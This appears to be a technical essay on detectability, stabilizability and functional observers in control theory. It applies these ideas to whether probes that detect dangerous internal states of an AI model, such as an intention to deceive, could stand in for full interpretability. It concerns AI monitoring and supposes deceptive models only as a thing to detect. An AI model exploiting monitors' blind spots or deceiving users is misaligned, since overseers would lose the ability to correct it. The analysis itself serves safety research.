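# Detectability and stabilizability as weaker targets than full interpretability

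## The idea in control theory and the question it raises for AI

Detectability and stabilizability are properties of dynamical systems that control engineers rely on when they cannot measure or steer everything inside a machine. A system is detectable if any internal motion that the measurements do not reveal dies away by itself, and stabilizable if any internal motion that the controls cannot influence does the same. These properties are weaker than the classical ones of observability, under which the measurements reveal all internal motion, and controllability, under which the controls can influence all of it. The weaker pair is usually enough to keep a machine stable.

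Some AI safety researchers reason similarly that people may not need to understand a whole neural network if they can detect and correct the dangerous things that happen inside it. Whether the comparison with control theory holds depends mostly on how the unexamined parts of the network behave.

### State, modes and the four properties

The vocabulary comes from Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963). The state of a system is, roughly, the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. For a set of moving particles, the state consists of their positions and momenta. The inputs are the external forces that act on the system, and an output is any variable that can be observed directly.

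Engineers get their cleanest results for linear systems, whose rules only add quantities together and scale them by fixed numbers. If time moves in steps, such a system obeys two equations:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

Here x is the state (a list of numbers), u the inputs and y the outputs. The matrix A determines how the state changes without any input, B how the inputs affect the state, and C how the outputs depend on the state.

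Without input, a linear system typically moves as a combination of independent patterns called modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue, the factor by which the pattern grows or shrinks at every step. With an eigenvalue of 0.5 the pattern halves each time, and with 2 it doubles. A negative or complex eigenvalue makes the pattern alternate or oscillate, but only the magnitude matters for stability. A mode is stable if its eigenvalue has magnitude below 1.

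A system is observable if an engineer can work out its whole state from the record of inputs and outputs. Detectability requires only that any modes the outputs don't reveal are stable. A system is controllable if inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. Stabilizability requires only that any modes the inputs can't affect are stable. Every observable system is therefore detectable and every controllable system is stabilizable, but the reverse isn't true in either case.

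A mode need not correspond to any single component of the machine. Friedland's textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* gives an example with four state variables, in which the input pushes all four and the output is a weighted sum of all four. Rewriting the equations in terms of modes shows that one mode is both visible in the output and reachable by the input, one is only visible, one is only reachable, and one is neither. A hidden mode's contributions to the various terms of the output cancel exactly, so an engineer who checked that a sensor was wired to every component would still have missed two of the four modes. This does no harm here because all four modes are stable.

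### A system with a hidden half

A smaller example shows how much depends on that last condition. Take two quantities, x₁ and x₂:

x₁(t+1) = 1.2·x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

Without intervention, the first quantity grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so it is about 9,100 times larger after 50 steps. A sensor measures it, and the input u can change it. The second quantity halves at each step, but it has no sensor and no input affects it. The two quantities do not affect each other, so each is a separate mode.

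Suppose the engineer sets u(t) = −0.4·y(t), which counteracts x₁ in proportion to its measured size. The factor 1.2 becomes 0.8, so x₁ shrinks, and x₂ shrinks on its own. The system is safe to run even though the engineer can't measure or influence x₂. It is detectable and stabilizable without being observable or controllable.

The engineer can estimate x₂ without measuring it. If she guesses zero and the true value is 8, her error is 8 at the start, 4 a step later, and less than 0.01 after ten steps. If random disturbances of size at most d hit x₂ at every step, their accumulated effect never exceeds 2d, because the old ones fade as new ones arrive.

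If the 0.5 becomes 1.1 and everything else stays the same, including the feedback, then with both quantities starting at 1 the system develops as follows.

| Step | Output y, in both versions | Hidden x₂ with factor 0.5 | Hidden x₂ with factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.00098 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.0115 | 0.00000095 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | practically 0 | 117 |

The second column applies to both versions because their outputs are identical. The outputs would match for any inputs and over any length of time, since x₂ enters neither the output nor the equation for x₁. The engineer therefore cannot tell from y which of the two systems she has. Starting x₂ at exactly zero would not help her much, because a disturbance of 0.001 grows to nearly 14 within 100 steps. Friedland makes the same point about hidden unstable parts in general, where any random disturbance, however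 small, sets off unlimited growth.

One might ask why anybody should care about a quantity that never affects the output. The answer is that y is only what the sensors record, and what matters may be something else. If x₂ is the temperature of a part with no thermometer on it, the part melts while the readings stay perfect. (In a real machine the heat would sooner or later disturb x₁ as well, so that the equations above would stop being true. By then the warning may come too late to be of use.)

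A hidden quantity with a factor of exactly 1, the borderline case between 0.5 and 1.1, neither grows nor fades. Friedland gives the physical example of a mass moved by a force, with a sensor for its velocity but none for its position. However well the controller manages the velocity, any error in the initial position stays in the system indefinitely. The error doesn't grow, but the system is still not detectable, because detectability requires hidden errors to die away.

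### Where the terms came from

The subject itself began with hidden unstable modes. Before the 1960s, engineers mostly described a system by its transfer function, a formula for how the system turns inputs into outputs when it starts at rest. One popular way to stabilize an unstable system was to put a second device, a compensator, in front of it and tune it to cancel the growing term in the combined formula. Engineers already knew that this did not work in practice, and they blamed the hardware, since no real device cancels the term perfectly.

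Kalman found a deeper reason, which Friedland dates to the mid-1950s. Even a perfect cancellation fails, because it makes the formula stable while the system stays unstable. The growing mode is still present, but either the input no longer affects it or it no longer appears in the output. Friedland demonstrates this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that balances upright on a moving base. When the tuning becomes exact, the control input no longer affects the falling motion, so the pendulum falls whatever the controller does, even though the formula still looks excellent.

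Kalman presented controllability and observability at the first congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, in Moscow in 1960. *Time-Invariant Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2025) quotes him describing the main contribution of a paper from that period as the "introduction and exploitation of the concepts of controllability and observability". In 1963 Kalman showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (1963), Gilbert attributed numerous inaccurate stability analyses in the literature of the time to a failure to account for all of a system's modes.

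The weaker pair came somewhat later. In a February technical report, *On Pole Assignment in Multi-Input Controllable Linear Systems*, Wonham (1967) proved that feedback can give a system any chosen eigenvalues exactly when the system is controllable (complex eigenvalues have to come in conjugate pairs). Choosing every eigenvalue is far more than stability requires. In the abstract of the journal version, published that December, Wonham added that feedback can stabilize a system if and only if its unstable modes are controllable. He also gave a corresponding condition for observers, which estimate the state from the outputs. Engineers now call these two conditions stabilizability and detectability, though it is less clear who chose the names, since Wonham's February report contains neither word.

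### The argument about AI

A neural network such as a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The numbers the layers compute are the network's activations. Researchers can record all of them but have difficulty working out what they mean.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person could name, such as the text being in French or a line of code containing an error. Researchers usually look for features in weighted combinations of many activations, because a single activation tends to respond to several unrelated things.

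A probe is a small classifier that recognises only one such property. To build a probe for false statements, for example, a researcher runs a few thousand true and false sentences through the network, records the activations for each, and fits a simple formula that separates the two groups.

A sparse autoencoder is a more ambitious tool, a second network with a narrower purpose. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers don't have to choose the features in advance, but they do have to work out afterwards what each one represents. The sum never matches the original activations perfectly, and the difference is part of the unexplained remainder, the part of a network's activations or computation that an interpretation does not account for.

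Full interpretability would leave no such remainder, because it means a complete and checked account of what every part of a network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work towards such accounts and do not claim to be near the end. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), written by a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and a number of universities, describes problems that remain unsolved. Targeted detection is a less demanding alternative in which researchers learn to recognise specified dangerous internal states, such as an intention to deceive the user, and leave the rest of the network unexplained.

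The case for being content with targeted detection has different advocates, who put it in different ways. Its skeleton seems to be this:

1. Safety needs only the dangerous states to be visible and correctable.
2. People can specify those states and recognise them when they occur.
3. What nobody examines is benign.

Testing the third premise requires a definition of "benign". Here it means that the unexamined part cannot cause a specified harm over a specified range of inputs and a specified time. Under this definition, even an unstable mode can be benign if the run is short enough and the standard of harm is tolerant enough. For example, the hidden quantity with the factor 1.1 grows less than sevenfold in 20 steps.

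The first two premises get most of the attention, perhaps because they lead directly to experiments, such as building a probe and counting how often it is right. But the third plays the same role as "every unobservable mode is stable" in the definition of detectability, and success with the second lends it very little support. A probe that recognised deception without error would be like a perfect sensor on x₁, which is compatible with either value of the hidden factor. To learn that the factor is 0.5, the engineer needs another source, such as the physics of the part, a bench test or a temporary sensor. She also has to learn that every other hidden mode is stable, because a single unstable one makes the system undetectable, even if a thousand others are stable.

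Redefining "dangerous states" can make either the second or the third premise easier to defend, but only by making the other harder. If the phrase covers anything in the network that could lead to harm, the third premise is true by definition, because whatever is left over is harmless. But the second premise then requires people to specify and recognise every possible source of harm, including those nobody has thought of, and it is hard to see how they could know their list was complete without understanding a good deal of the rest of the network. If the phrase covers only the states on some agreed list, the second premise becomes a manageable engineering problem, but the third is again a separate claim about the world, that the states not on the list are harmless.

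The AI researcher has one advantage over the engineer. No sensor reaches the engineer's x₂, whereas a developer can read every weight and activation of her own model. "Unexamined" in the third premise means that nobody has worked out what the numbers do, though in principle somebody could. But the engineer can tell that x₂ is benign from the factor 0.5 in the equation. A developer cannot tell this by looking at billions of weights, so she would need some other way to show that the part she has not examined is benign.

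## What the theorems guarantee when part of the state is hidden

In the two-state example, each quantity had its own equation, so it was easy to see which one was hidden and whether it died away. In a larger system, the variables influence one another, and a hidden mode can be spread over all of them. Linear control theory has a procedure for finding the hidden part of such a system and proofs of what feedback can achieve despite it. Both require knowing the matrices A, B and C.

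### Splitting the system into four parts

Suppose the input is zero, so that the outputs depend only on the initial state x(0). They are y(0) = C·x(0), y(1) = C·A·x(0), y(2) = C·A²·x(0) and so on. If an initial state makes every one of these zero, the sensors cannot distinguish it from no motion at all. An engineer has to check only the first n outputs, where n is the number of state variables, because Aⁿ is always a weighted sum of lower powers of A and the later outputs contain nothing new. She stacks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into one tall matrix, the observability matrix O. The states with O·x = 0 form the unobservable subspace. (A known input makes no difference, since she can compute its effect on the outputs and subtract it.)

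Inputs can drive a system from zero to exactly those states that are weighted sums of the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B. These states form the reachable subspace.

In the two-state example, the rows of O are (1, 0) and (1.2, 0), so a state is invisible when its x₁ is zero. The columns B and AB are also (1, 0) and (1.2, 0), so the input can reach only states whose x₂ is zero.

The Kalman decomposition is a change of variables that uses both subspaces to sort the state into four parts.

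| Part of the state | Do inputs affect it? | Do outputs reveal it? | Property that requires it to be stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable and observable | yes | yes | neither |
| Reachable but unobservable | yes | no | detectability |
| Observable but unreachable | no | yes | stabilizability |
| Unreachable and unobservable | no | no | both |

Friedland's four-variable system has one mode in each row. In the two-state example, x₁ belongs to the top row and x₂ to the bottom row.

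The split between what the outputs reveal and what they don't is easiest to see in equations. In the new variables, with x_o for the observable part and x_u for the unobservable part, the system is:

x_o(t+1) = A_o·x_o(t) + B_o·u(t)

x_u(t+1) = A_uo·x_o(t) + A_u·x_u(t) + B_u·u(t)

y(t) = C_o·x_o(t)

The first line contains no x_u, because anything that influenced x_o would eventually affect the outputs. The observable part can still influence the hidden part. Because influence runs in only one direction, the eigenvalues of A are those of A_o together with those of A_u, and the system is detectable exactly when every eigenvalue of A_u has magnitude below 1.

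### A rank test for hidden modes

The engineer can also look for hidden modes without changing variables. Such a mode is a nonzero state v with A·v = λ·v and C·v = 0. It is multiplied by λ at every step and never produces any output. Now put the matrix λI − A on top of C, where I is the identity matrix. A hidden mode with eigenvalue λ exists exactly when the combined matrix has rank below n, the rank being the number of independent columns. This gives the Hautus tests:

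- A system is observable if and only if the combined matrix has rank n for every complex number λ.
- It is detectable if and only if the rank is n for every λ with magnitude 1 or more.

Only the eigenvalues of A need checking, because λI − A already has rank n for any other λ. The tests are named after Malo Hautus, though Popov and Belevitch also contributed to them in the 1960s and Gilbert had a special case in 1963.

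The two-state example has eigenvalues 1.2 and 0.5. For λ = 1.2, the combined matrix has rows (0, 0), (0, 0.7) and (1, 0), so its rank is 2. For λ = 0.5, the rows are (−0.7, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The second column is all zeros, so the rank is 1. The system therefore fails the observability test, but it passes the detectability test, which excludes λ = 0.5 because it is below 1. If the hidden state's eigenvalue were 1.1 instead, the second column would be all zeros at λ = 1.1, which the detectability test includes, so the system would fail.

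To test the inputs, the engineer puts B beside λI − A instead of putting C beneath it. The system is controllable if this matrix has rank n for every λ, and stabilizable if it has rank n for every λ of magnitude 1 or more. In the example, the matrix again has rank less than n only at λ = 0.5, so the system is stabilizable but not controllable.

### Estimating what the sensors do not show

An observer is a program that runs a copy of the model beside the machine and corrects the copy with the measurements. Its estimate x̂ obeys:

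x̂(t+1) = A·x̂(t) + B·u(t) + L·(y(t) − C·x̂(t))

The last bracket is the difference between the measured output and the output the copy predicts. The engineer chooses the gain matrix L, which determines how strongly that difference corrects each part of the estimate.

Let e = x − x̂ be the error. Subtracting the observer's equation from the system's gives

e(t+1) = A·x(t) − A·x̂(t) − L·(C·x(t) − C·x̂(t)) = (A − LC)·e(t).

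The input cancels out of the error because the machine and the copy both receive it. The error converges to zero from every starting value if and only if all eigenvalues of A − LC have magnitude below 1.

Whether some L achieves this depends only on the hidden modes. If v is a hidden mode with eigenvalue λ, then C·v = 0, so (A − LC)·v = A·v = λ·v for every L. No gain can change how an error in that direction develops, and if λ has magnitude 1 or more, the error never dies out. Detectability is therefore necessary. It is also sufficient, by the decomposition above. The pair A_o, C_o is observable, so by Wonham's theorem about choosing eigenvalues, applied to observers rather than controllers, some gain makes the error in x_o shrink to zero. The error in x_u then follows its own stable motion, plus a fading contribution from the error in x_o, so it also goes to zero.

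In the example, L = (1, 0) corrects only the estimate of x₁. The matrix A − LC then has 0.2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If both errors start at 8, after three steps the error in x₁ is 0.064 and the error in x₂ is 1. The engineer can choose L to make the first factor any number, but the 0.5 remains for every L. The observer gets no information about the hidden quantity x₂ from the measurements. Its estimate of x₂ becomes accurate because the effect of the starting state dies out in both the machine and the copy.

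This works only if the copy has the right factor. If the real factor is 1.1 and the copy uses 0.5, the estimate of x₂ shrinks to zero while x₂ grows. The correction term also shrinks to zero because the measured and predicted outputs agree.

The rank tests also give yes-or-no answers, which can make a system look better than it is. A barely visible mode can pass the observability test but may be little better than a hidden one in practice. Suppose the hidden factor is 1.1 and the sensor picks up a trace of x₂, so that y = x₁ + 0.001·x₂. The system is now observable, but giving A − LC two eigenvalues of 0.5 requires L = (4.9, −3600). With that gain, a sensor error of 0.01 shifts the estimate of x₂ by 36 in a single step.

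### Feedback from an estimate

If an engineer could measure the whole state, she would use feedback of the form u = −K·x, which turns the system into x(t+1) = (A − BK)·x(t). A matrix K that makes this stable exists exactly when the system is stabilizable, as Wonham showed. Without the full state she can try the estimate instead, u = −K·x̂, and hope that the errors do no damage. Since x̂ = x − e, the combination of machine and observer obeys:

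x(t+1) = (A − BK)·x(t) + BK·e(t)

e(t+1) = (A − LC)·e(t)

The estimation error disturbs the state, but the state does not appear in the equation for the error. The eigenvalues of the combined system are therefore those of A − BK together with those of A − LC. This result, called the separation principle, lets a designer build the controller as if she could see the whole state, build the observer as if nobody were controlling the machine, and connect the two without changing the eigenvalues of either. In the example, K = (0.4, 0) and L = (1, 0) give eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.5 from the controller, and 0.2 and 0.5 from the observer.

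Feedback from the outputs can therefore stabilize any linear system that is both stabilizable and detectable. The converse also holds. Suppose a hidden mode v doesn't die away, and the same controller is run twice, once from a state x and once from x + v. For equal inputs the two runs have equal outputs, so the controller, which receives only the outputs, applies the same inputs in both. The difference between the runs is λᵗ·v, which never shrinks, so at most one of them can settle at zero. This argument applies to any controller, including a nonlinear one with unlimited memory and computing time.

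However, the controller may need some memory. In the two-state example, multiplying the current reading by −0.4 was enough. That method fails for a frictionless mass with a position sensor, because a force proportional to the displacement acts like a spring and the mass oscillates forever. The controller also needs an estimate of the velocity, which an observer can supply.

The separation principle does not hold for nonlinear systems in general. The derivation used the fact that A·x − A·x̂ depends only on the difference between x and x̂. In a nonlinear system, how the error grows can also depend on the state itself, which in turn depends on the controller.

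### When only one quantity matters

Targeted detection aims to estimate less than the whole state. The corresponding problem in control theory is to estimate one chosen quantity z = F·x, where x is the state and F is a row of weights. *Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2023) traces estimators of this type to a 1971 paper by Luenberger, where the purpose was to save computation. Later authors used the same idea for systems whose full state cannot be estimated.

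The condition for estimating the wanted quantity z is functional detectability, which means that every mode must be stable, be observable or contribute nothing to z. The third option is new, and it permits hidden modes that grow. For example, the two-state system with the hidden factor 1.1 is not detectable, but the engineer can still estimate z = x₁ because the growing mode doesn't affect it. She can't estimate z = x₂, or even z = x₁ + 0.001·x₂, because x₂ eventually outgrows any small weight, so the weight of a growing hidden mode in z must be exactly zero.

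Functional detectability also guarantees less. It lets the engineer track z but doesn't help her stabilize everything else, because the two-run argument still applies to any growing hidden mode. In the argument about AI, it weakens the third premise from "what nobody examines dies away" to "what nobody examines dies away or has no bearing on z". Then z has to include all the harm that people care about.

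Checking irrelevance one mode at a time can give the wrong answer. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, give an example with three variables, which can be read as the position, velocity and constant acceleration of an object. The sensor measures acceleration, and the quantity wanted is velocity. The system's only independent mode in the strict sense is a fixed offset in position. The sensor doesn't reveal this offset, but the offset doesn't matter for velocity, so a Hautus-style test extended to the chosen quantity passes. However, velocity can't be worked out from acceleration without knowing the initial velocity. The test doesn't detect this problem because an unknown velocity is part of a chain that feeds the position, rather than a mode of its own.

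Such chains arise when a system has too few independent modes to describe all its motion. When there are enough modes, the simple test is valid, and Montanari and colleagues identify a wider class of systems where it also works. Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, gives a rank test for functional detectability that uses whole chains and correctly rejects the velocity example. *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026) also defines functional detectability through the chains. When z is the entire state, this definition reduces to ordinary detectability.

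Steering a quantity and estimating it are not mirror images here, though they are when the target is the whole state. Let z = x₁ + x₂ in the two-state example. The input can bring z to any value by way of x₁, even though it has no effect on x₂. The output does not determine z, because half of z is invisible. For steering it is enough that part of the quantity is within reach, whereas exact estimation needs all of it to be visible. (The controller would of course have to know x₂ in order to choose the right input, so the ability to steer z may be of little use by itself.)

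### Placing sensors in large networks

How much an engineer saves by caring about only a few quantities depends on the system. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, studied this for networks with thousands of variables. They draw the system as a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. A target variable can then be estimated, for almost all strengths of the influences, if a path of arrows leads from it to some sensor. (There is a further condition, which holds whenever each target directly influences its own rate of change.)

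In the metabolic networks studied, making the full state observable would require sensors on 8 to 16% of all metabolites. If the targets are a randomly chosen 1% of metabolites, sensors on 0.17 to 0.24% of all metabolites are enough, which is one sensor for every four to six targets on average. A single well-placed sensor makes 78 to 85% of the metabolites observable, so targets chosen only from this group would need even fewer sensors.

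Fewer sensors can mean a larger model, however. Even when an engineer wants only one number, the observer usually has to estimate some auxiliary variables too, and how many depends on where the sensors are. In one of the paper's small networks, with ten variables, two sensors and one target, an observer with two variables is enough, while an ordinary observer of the whole state needs eight. When one sensor is removed, the target remains observable but the observer needs seven variables. *A Minimum-Order Functional Observer Beyond the Darouach and Luenberger Constructions* (2026) likewise includes an unobservable system for which the simplest type of functional observer fails but one of intermediate size works.

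Montanari and colleagues simulated an attack on a standard model of a power grid with 118 buses, the junctions where generators, loads and lines meet, 18 of which had sensors. The attacker replaced one sensor's signal with a copy of a neighbouring bus's signal just as a small disturbance hit the grid. Observers that each used half of the sensors estimated what the compromised sensor should show, and after about a quarter of a second the mismatch was large enough to identify the attack reliably. Designing these observers took up to a hundred times less computing time than designing ones that estimate the full state.

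The result has two limits that matter beyond power grids. The observers rely on a linear approximation around the grid's normal operating point, so a disturbance that moves the grid to a different equilibrium requires new observers. And the graph method establishes observability only "with probability 1", which leaves out exact coincidences between the numbers, such as the cancellation in Friedland's example. An exact cancellation may be unlikely in a system nobody designed to have one, but a near-cancellation is more likely, and it leads to the enormous gains described above for a barely visible mode. Montanari and colleagues also note that the smallest sufficient set of sensors does not guarantee a good estimate of the full state.

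### Inputs that nobody records

The error equation was simple because the observer received the input, so the input cancelled. If the system also has inputs that nobody records, the stability of the hidden motion may no longer be enough. The first section's bound of 2d on the effect of disturbances relied on the disturbances being limited in size. Darouach allows unknown inputs of any size and asks when a chosen quantity must still die away if the outputs stay at zero. Darouach calls this property strong functional detectability.

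His simplest example has one variable x, in continuous time. Its rate of change is −0.5·x + d, where d is the unknown input, and the sensor measures x − d. With no input, x decays. But if d always equals x, the sensor reads zero while the rate of change becomes +0.5·x, and x grows about 148-fold in ten units of time. The system is therefore not strongly detectable, even though its only mode is stable. It would be strongly detectable if x decayed at a rate above 1 without input, because x would then still decay under any input that keeps the sensor at zero.

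In another of Darouach's examples, by contrast, some motions grow without producing any output, but the chosen quantity depends only on a part of the state that decays whatever the unknown inputs do. As before, whether hidden growth matters depends on what the engineer wants to know, but now she also has to know how an unrecorded input can enter the system. If the outputs only approach zero instead of staying there, the guarantee requires a further condition, because inputs can cause lasting changes in the chosen quantity whose effect on the outputs fades.

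### Nonlinear systems

A nonlinear system has no modes in the sense used so far, because adding two of its motions generally doesn't give another possible motion. The usual alternative is to compare pairs of possible histories that have the same disturbances and produce the same measurements. If the chosen quantity z eventually agrees in every such pair, an estimator may be able to recover it. No estimator can reliably do so if z can keep differing between two histories whose measurements always match.

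Muntwiler and colleagues formalize this as functional detectability for nonlinear discrete-time systems. For any two histories, the difference in z at time t must be no larger than the largest of three terms. One depends on the difference between the initial states, one on the differences in the disturbances so far, and one on the differences in the measurements so far. Each difference's contribution shrinks to zero over time.

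This condition is provably necessary and sufficient for a stable estimator to exist, meaning one whose errors obey a bound of the same form. The proof of necessity is short. A stable estimator given the exact initial state, disturbances and measurements of history 2 must return the exact z of history 2. If the real history was history 1, those data were false, but the estimator's error bound still holds, so it limits the difference between the two values of z as the detectability condition requires.

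The proof of sufficiency constructs an estimator that, at every step, searches all the histories the model permits for the one that best fits all measurements so far, giving less weight to older data. The search grows as data accumulate, but in the paper's example it took less than 80 milliseconds on a laptop after 150 steps.

That example is a power grid with four buses in a ring. Each bus has a phase angle, a frequency, a load and a mechanical power input, which makes 16 state variables. Sensors measure the four frequencies and the four power inputs. In steady state, the power input at a bus equals its load plus the power flowing out along the lines, which depends on the phase angles. Different combinations of loads and angles therefore give identical readings. Loads and angles also don't decay on their own, so neither the full state nor the load at any individual bus is detectable.

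The total load can still be estimated. When the four equations are added, the flows cancel because what leaves one bus enters another. The resulting equation gives the total load in terms of the power inputs, the frequencies and their rates of change, and two successive sets of readings supply all of these. In the simulation, the estimate of the total quickly came close to the true value and stayed there, while the estimates for the individual buses were far off. An estimator can thus get z right while getting most of the state wrong. That is good enough for an operator worried about an overall shortage of power, but it would not warn her that one bus was overloaded while another had spare capacity.

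### The Lyapunov function as a certificate

Applying the nonlinear definition directly would require comparing every pair of histories over unlimited time. A Lyapunov function replaces this with a condition on single steps. In its basic form, it is a function V that assigns each state a non-negative number, like the energy in a mechanical system, and decreases at every step unless the system is at rest. An engineer can prove that the system settles without computing any trajectories by showing that V shrinks by some fixed proportion at every step.

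For detectability V must be large whenever the state is large, and it may increase only if the inputs or outputs account for the increase. In the two-state example with the hidden factor 0.5, V = |x₁| + |x₂| will do. The equations give

V(t+1) ≤ 0.5·V(t) + 0.7·|y(t)| + |u(t)|.

When the input and output are both zero, V at least halves at every step, so the hidden state cannot stay large. No such function exists when the hidden factor is 1.1. If x₁ and u are zero, the output is also zero, so V would have to shrink while x₂ grew, but V must be large whenever the state is large.

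The same inequality lets an engineer bound the size of the state using only recorded inputs and outputs. She starts with any guess p and updates it by p(t+1) = 0.5·p(t) + 0.7·|y(t)| + |u(t)|. If the guess was too low, the shortfall at least halves at every step, so p soon becomes an upper bound on |x₁| + |x₂| to any accuracy she wants. In *Input-Output-to-State Stability*, Krichman, Sontag and Wang prove the general result for nonlinear systems in continuous time. They show that a smooth function satisfying this type of inequality exists exactly when recorded inputs and outputs suffice to bound the size of the state, and they note that such a bound is often all that control requires. The bound is close to the report's definition of "benign" because it limits how large the hidden part can become without identifying what that part is doing.

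A bound on size is still weaker than an estimate. If a sensor measures only the magnitude of a constant quantity, an engineer knows its size exactly but can never learn its sign. This gap cannot occur in a linear system, because the difference between two possible histories is itself a possible history. For nonlinear systems, Schiller and Müller (2023) therefore work with pairs of histories in *On an integral variant of incremental input/output-to-state stability*. They prove that a condition on such pairs is necessary for a robustly stable estimator of the full state to exist, and is equivalent to the existence of a Lyapunov function.

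Muntwiler and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for a chosen quantity z. Their Lyapunov function W takes two states and must be large whenever they differ in z. It may be zero for states that differ only in ways that never affect z, so a hidden part of the state can grow without increasing W. In the two-state system with factor 1.1 and z = x₁, W can be the difference between the two values of x₁, which does not depend on x₂.

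Such a function can serve as a certificate because others can check it without trusting how it was found. The check is a single inequality, but it must hold for every pair of states and every disturbance that the system permits. Finding the function is harder. For linear systems, an engineer can construct a quadratic one from the matrices of a working functional observer. For nonlinear systems, Muntwiler and colleagues say that deriving one explicitly is generally difficult. In their existence proof, they define W as a worst case over all pairs of future histories, which is no easier to compute than the original condition is to check. They also describe a simpler estimator that an engineer can run without knowing W, provided that differences fade at an exponential rate and her weights on old data fade slowly enough. But unless she has established that the system has this property, she has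 no proof that the estimates are right.

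## What must be known about the hidden part

The observer, the separation principle and the rank tests all require a known matrix A. An engineer who built the machine may be able to calculate A from physics. If she is given a finished machine instead, she has to find out by experiment whether the hidden part dies away, and some experiments can't settle this no matter how long she runs them.

### Behaviour with the hidden part deleted

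The easiest experiment is to apply inputs and record the outputs. Every linear system has a minimal realization, the smallest system that gives the same outputs for every input when both start from rest. Engineers obtain it by keeping the reachable and observable part of the Kalman decomposition and deleting the rest. In the two-state example, this leaves the single equation x₁(t+1) = 1.2·x₁(t) + u(t), with y = x₁. The reduced system has no hidden part, so it is detectable, yet it gives exactly the same outputs as the version whose hidden quantity grows by a factor of 1.1.

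She can also go the other way and add a hidden variable with any factor she likes, or a hundred of them, without changing a single output. However complete it is, a record of behaviour therefore can't establish detectability. It doesn't even determine how many state variables there are. (Starting from rest matters for modes that the outputs reveal but the inputs can't reach, because such a mode shows up if it is already moving when the test begins. A mode that the outputs don't reveal never shows up.)

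This argument requires the mode to be exactly hidden. Suppose x₂ starts at 1, grows by a factor of 1.1 each step, and leaks into the output with a weight of 0.001. After 20 steps its contribution to the output is still below 0.007, which ordinary sensor noise could conceal. The contribution passes 1 after 73 steps, when x₂ itself has passed 1,000. So a behavioural test can catch a leaking mode, but perhaps only after the damage is done. Testing AI models is harder still, because testers can only sample the possible inputs.

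### What recorded states can establish

Suppose the engineer temporarily attaches a sensor to every state variable and records the states. What could she conclude about the machine after the sensors are removed?

van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, introduced a general way to answer such questions. Take all the systems that could have produced the recorded data. The real system is one of them, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the others, so the engineer may conclude that it has some property only if every one of them does. If so, the data are informative for that property. An extreme case, which van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, use as an illustration, is a record in which all inputs and outputs are zero. It is a perfectly accurate record and reveals almost nothing about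 the system.

Eising and Trentelman (2020), in *Informativity of noisy data for structural properties of linear systems*, applied this approach to detectability. They assume that the engineer knows B and C but not A, as she might in a network where she knows which nodes receive inputs and which carry sensors, but not how the nodes influence one another. Let X₋ be the matrix whose columns are the recorded states except the last, X₊ the matrix of the states one step later, and U₋ the matrix of inputs. Without noise, the data establish detectability if and only if two conditions hold:

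- Every state x with C·x = 0 is a weighted sum of recorded states. In symbols, ker C ⊆ im X₋.
- For every complex λ of magnitude 1 or more, the matrix with X₊ − B·U₋ − λ·X₋ on top of C·X₋ has the same rank as X₋.

The first condition requires every state for which the permanent sensors read zero to be a weighted sum of recorded states. If some such state v were not, the data wouldn't restrict what A does to v. Some matrix that fits the data would then double v at every step, and under that matrix v would be a hidden growing mode. The second condition is the Hautus test with data in place of A, since X₊ − B·U₋ equals A·X₋.

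In the two-state example, the permanent sensor misses the direction (0, 1). If x₂ is zero throughout the recording, every recorded state is a multiple of (1, 0), so the coverage condition fails no matter how long the recording is or how much x₁ moves. The engineer then learns the first column of A but nothing about the second. If x₂ is nonzero even once, a single step can be enough to meet the coverage condition.

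| Recorded steps, with the effect of u subtracted | What they determine | Is the system detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, all with x₂ = 0 | at most the first column of A | undecided |
| One, from (0, 1) to (0, 0.5) | the second column of A | yes |
| One, from (0, 1) to (0, 1.1) | the second column of A | no |

In the middle case the engineer knows nothing about how x₁ develops. She doesn't need to, because she will have a sensor on it.

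Getting x₂ to move may be the hard part, though. The input doesn't affect it, so if it starts at zero, running the machine normally will never produce the recording she needs. Besides a temporary sensor, she needs a temporary way to push x₂, or a chance disturbance that moves it.

### Whether the weaker target is cheaper

Although detectability is a weaker property than observability, establishing it from data still requires the engineer to visit every hidden direction. Eising and Trentelman's conditions for the two properties include the same coverage condition. They differ only in the rank condition, which for observability must hold for every λ, including those of magnitude below 1.

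Suppose a machine has 1,000 state variables and 10 independent sensors. The states for which every sensor reads zero form a 990-dimensional space, so an engineer needs at least 990 recorded steps from linearly independent states to establish detectability. If she knows the input matrix B, 1,000 such steps would be enough to determine the state matrix A. Establishing detectability therefore requires at most one per cent fewer steps, and the difference shrinks with fewer sensors. If she doesn't know the sensor matrix C either, the difference disappears. Eising and Trentelman report, without giving the proof, that the recorded states must then span the whole state space, in which case the data determine both A and C.

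A result of van Waarde and colleagues explains why so much must be known. For a system without inputs that obeys x(t+1) = A·x(t), recorded states alone can show that the system is stable only if they determine A uniquely. Otherwise there is a direction z at right angles to every recorded state, and adding any multiple of z·zᵀ to A gives another matrix that fits the data. A large enough multiple makes the sum of the eigenvalues so large that at least one has magnitude above 1, which makes the system with that matrix unstable.

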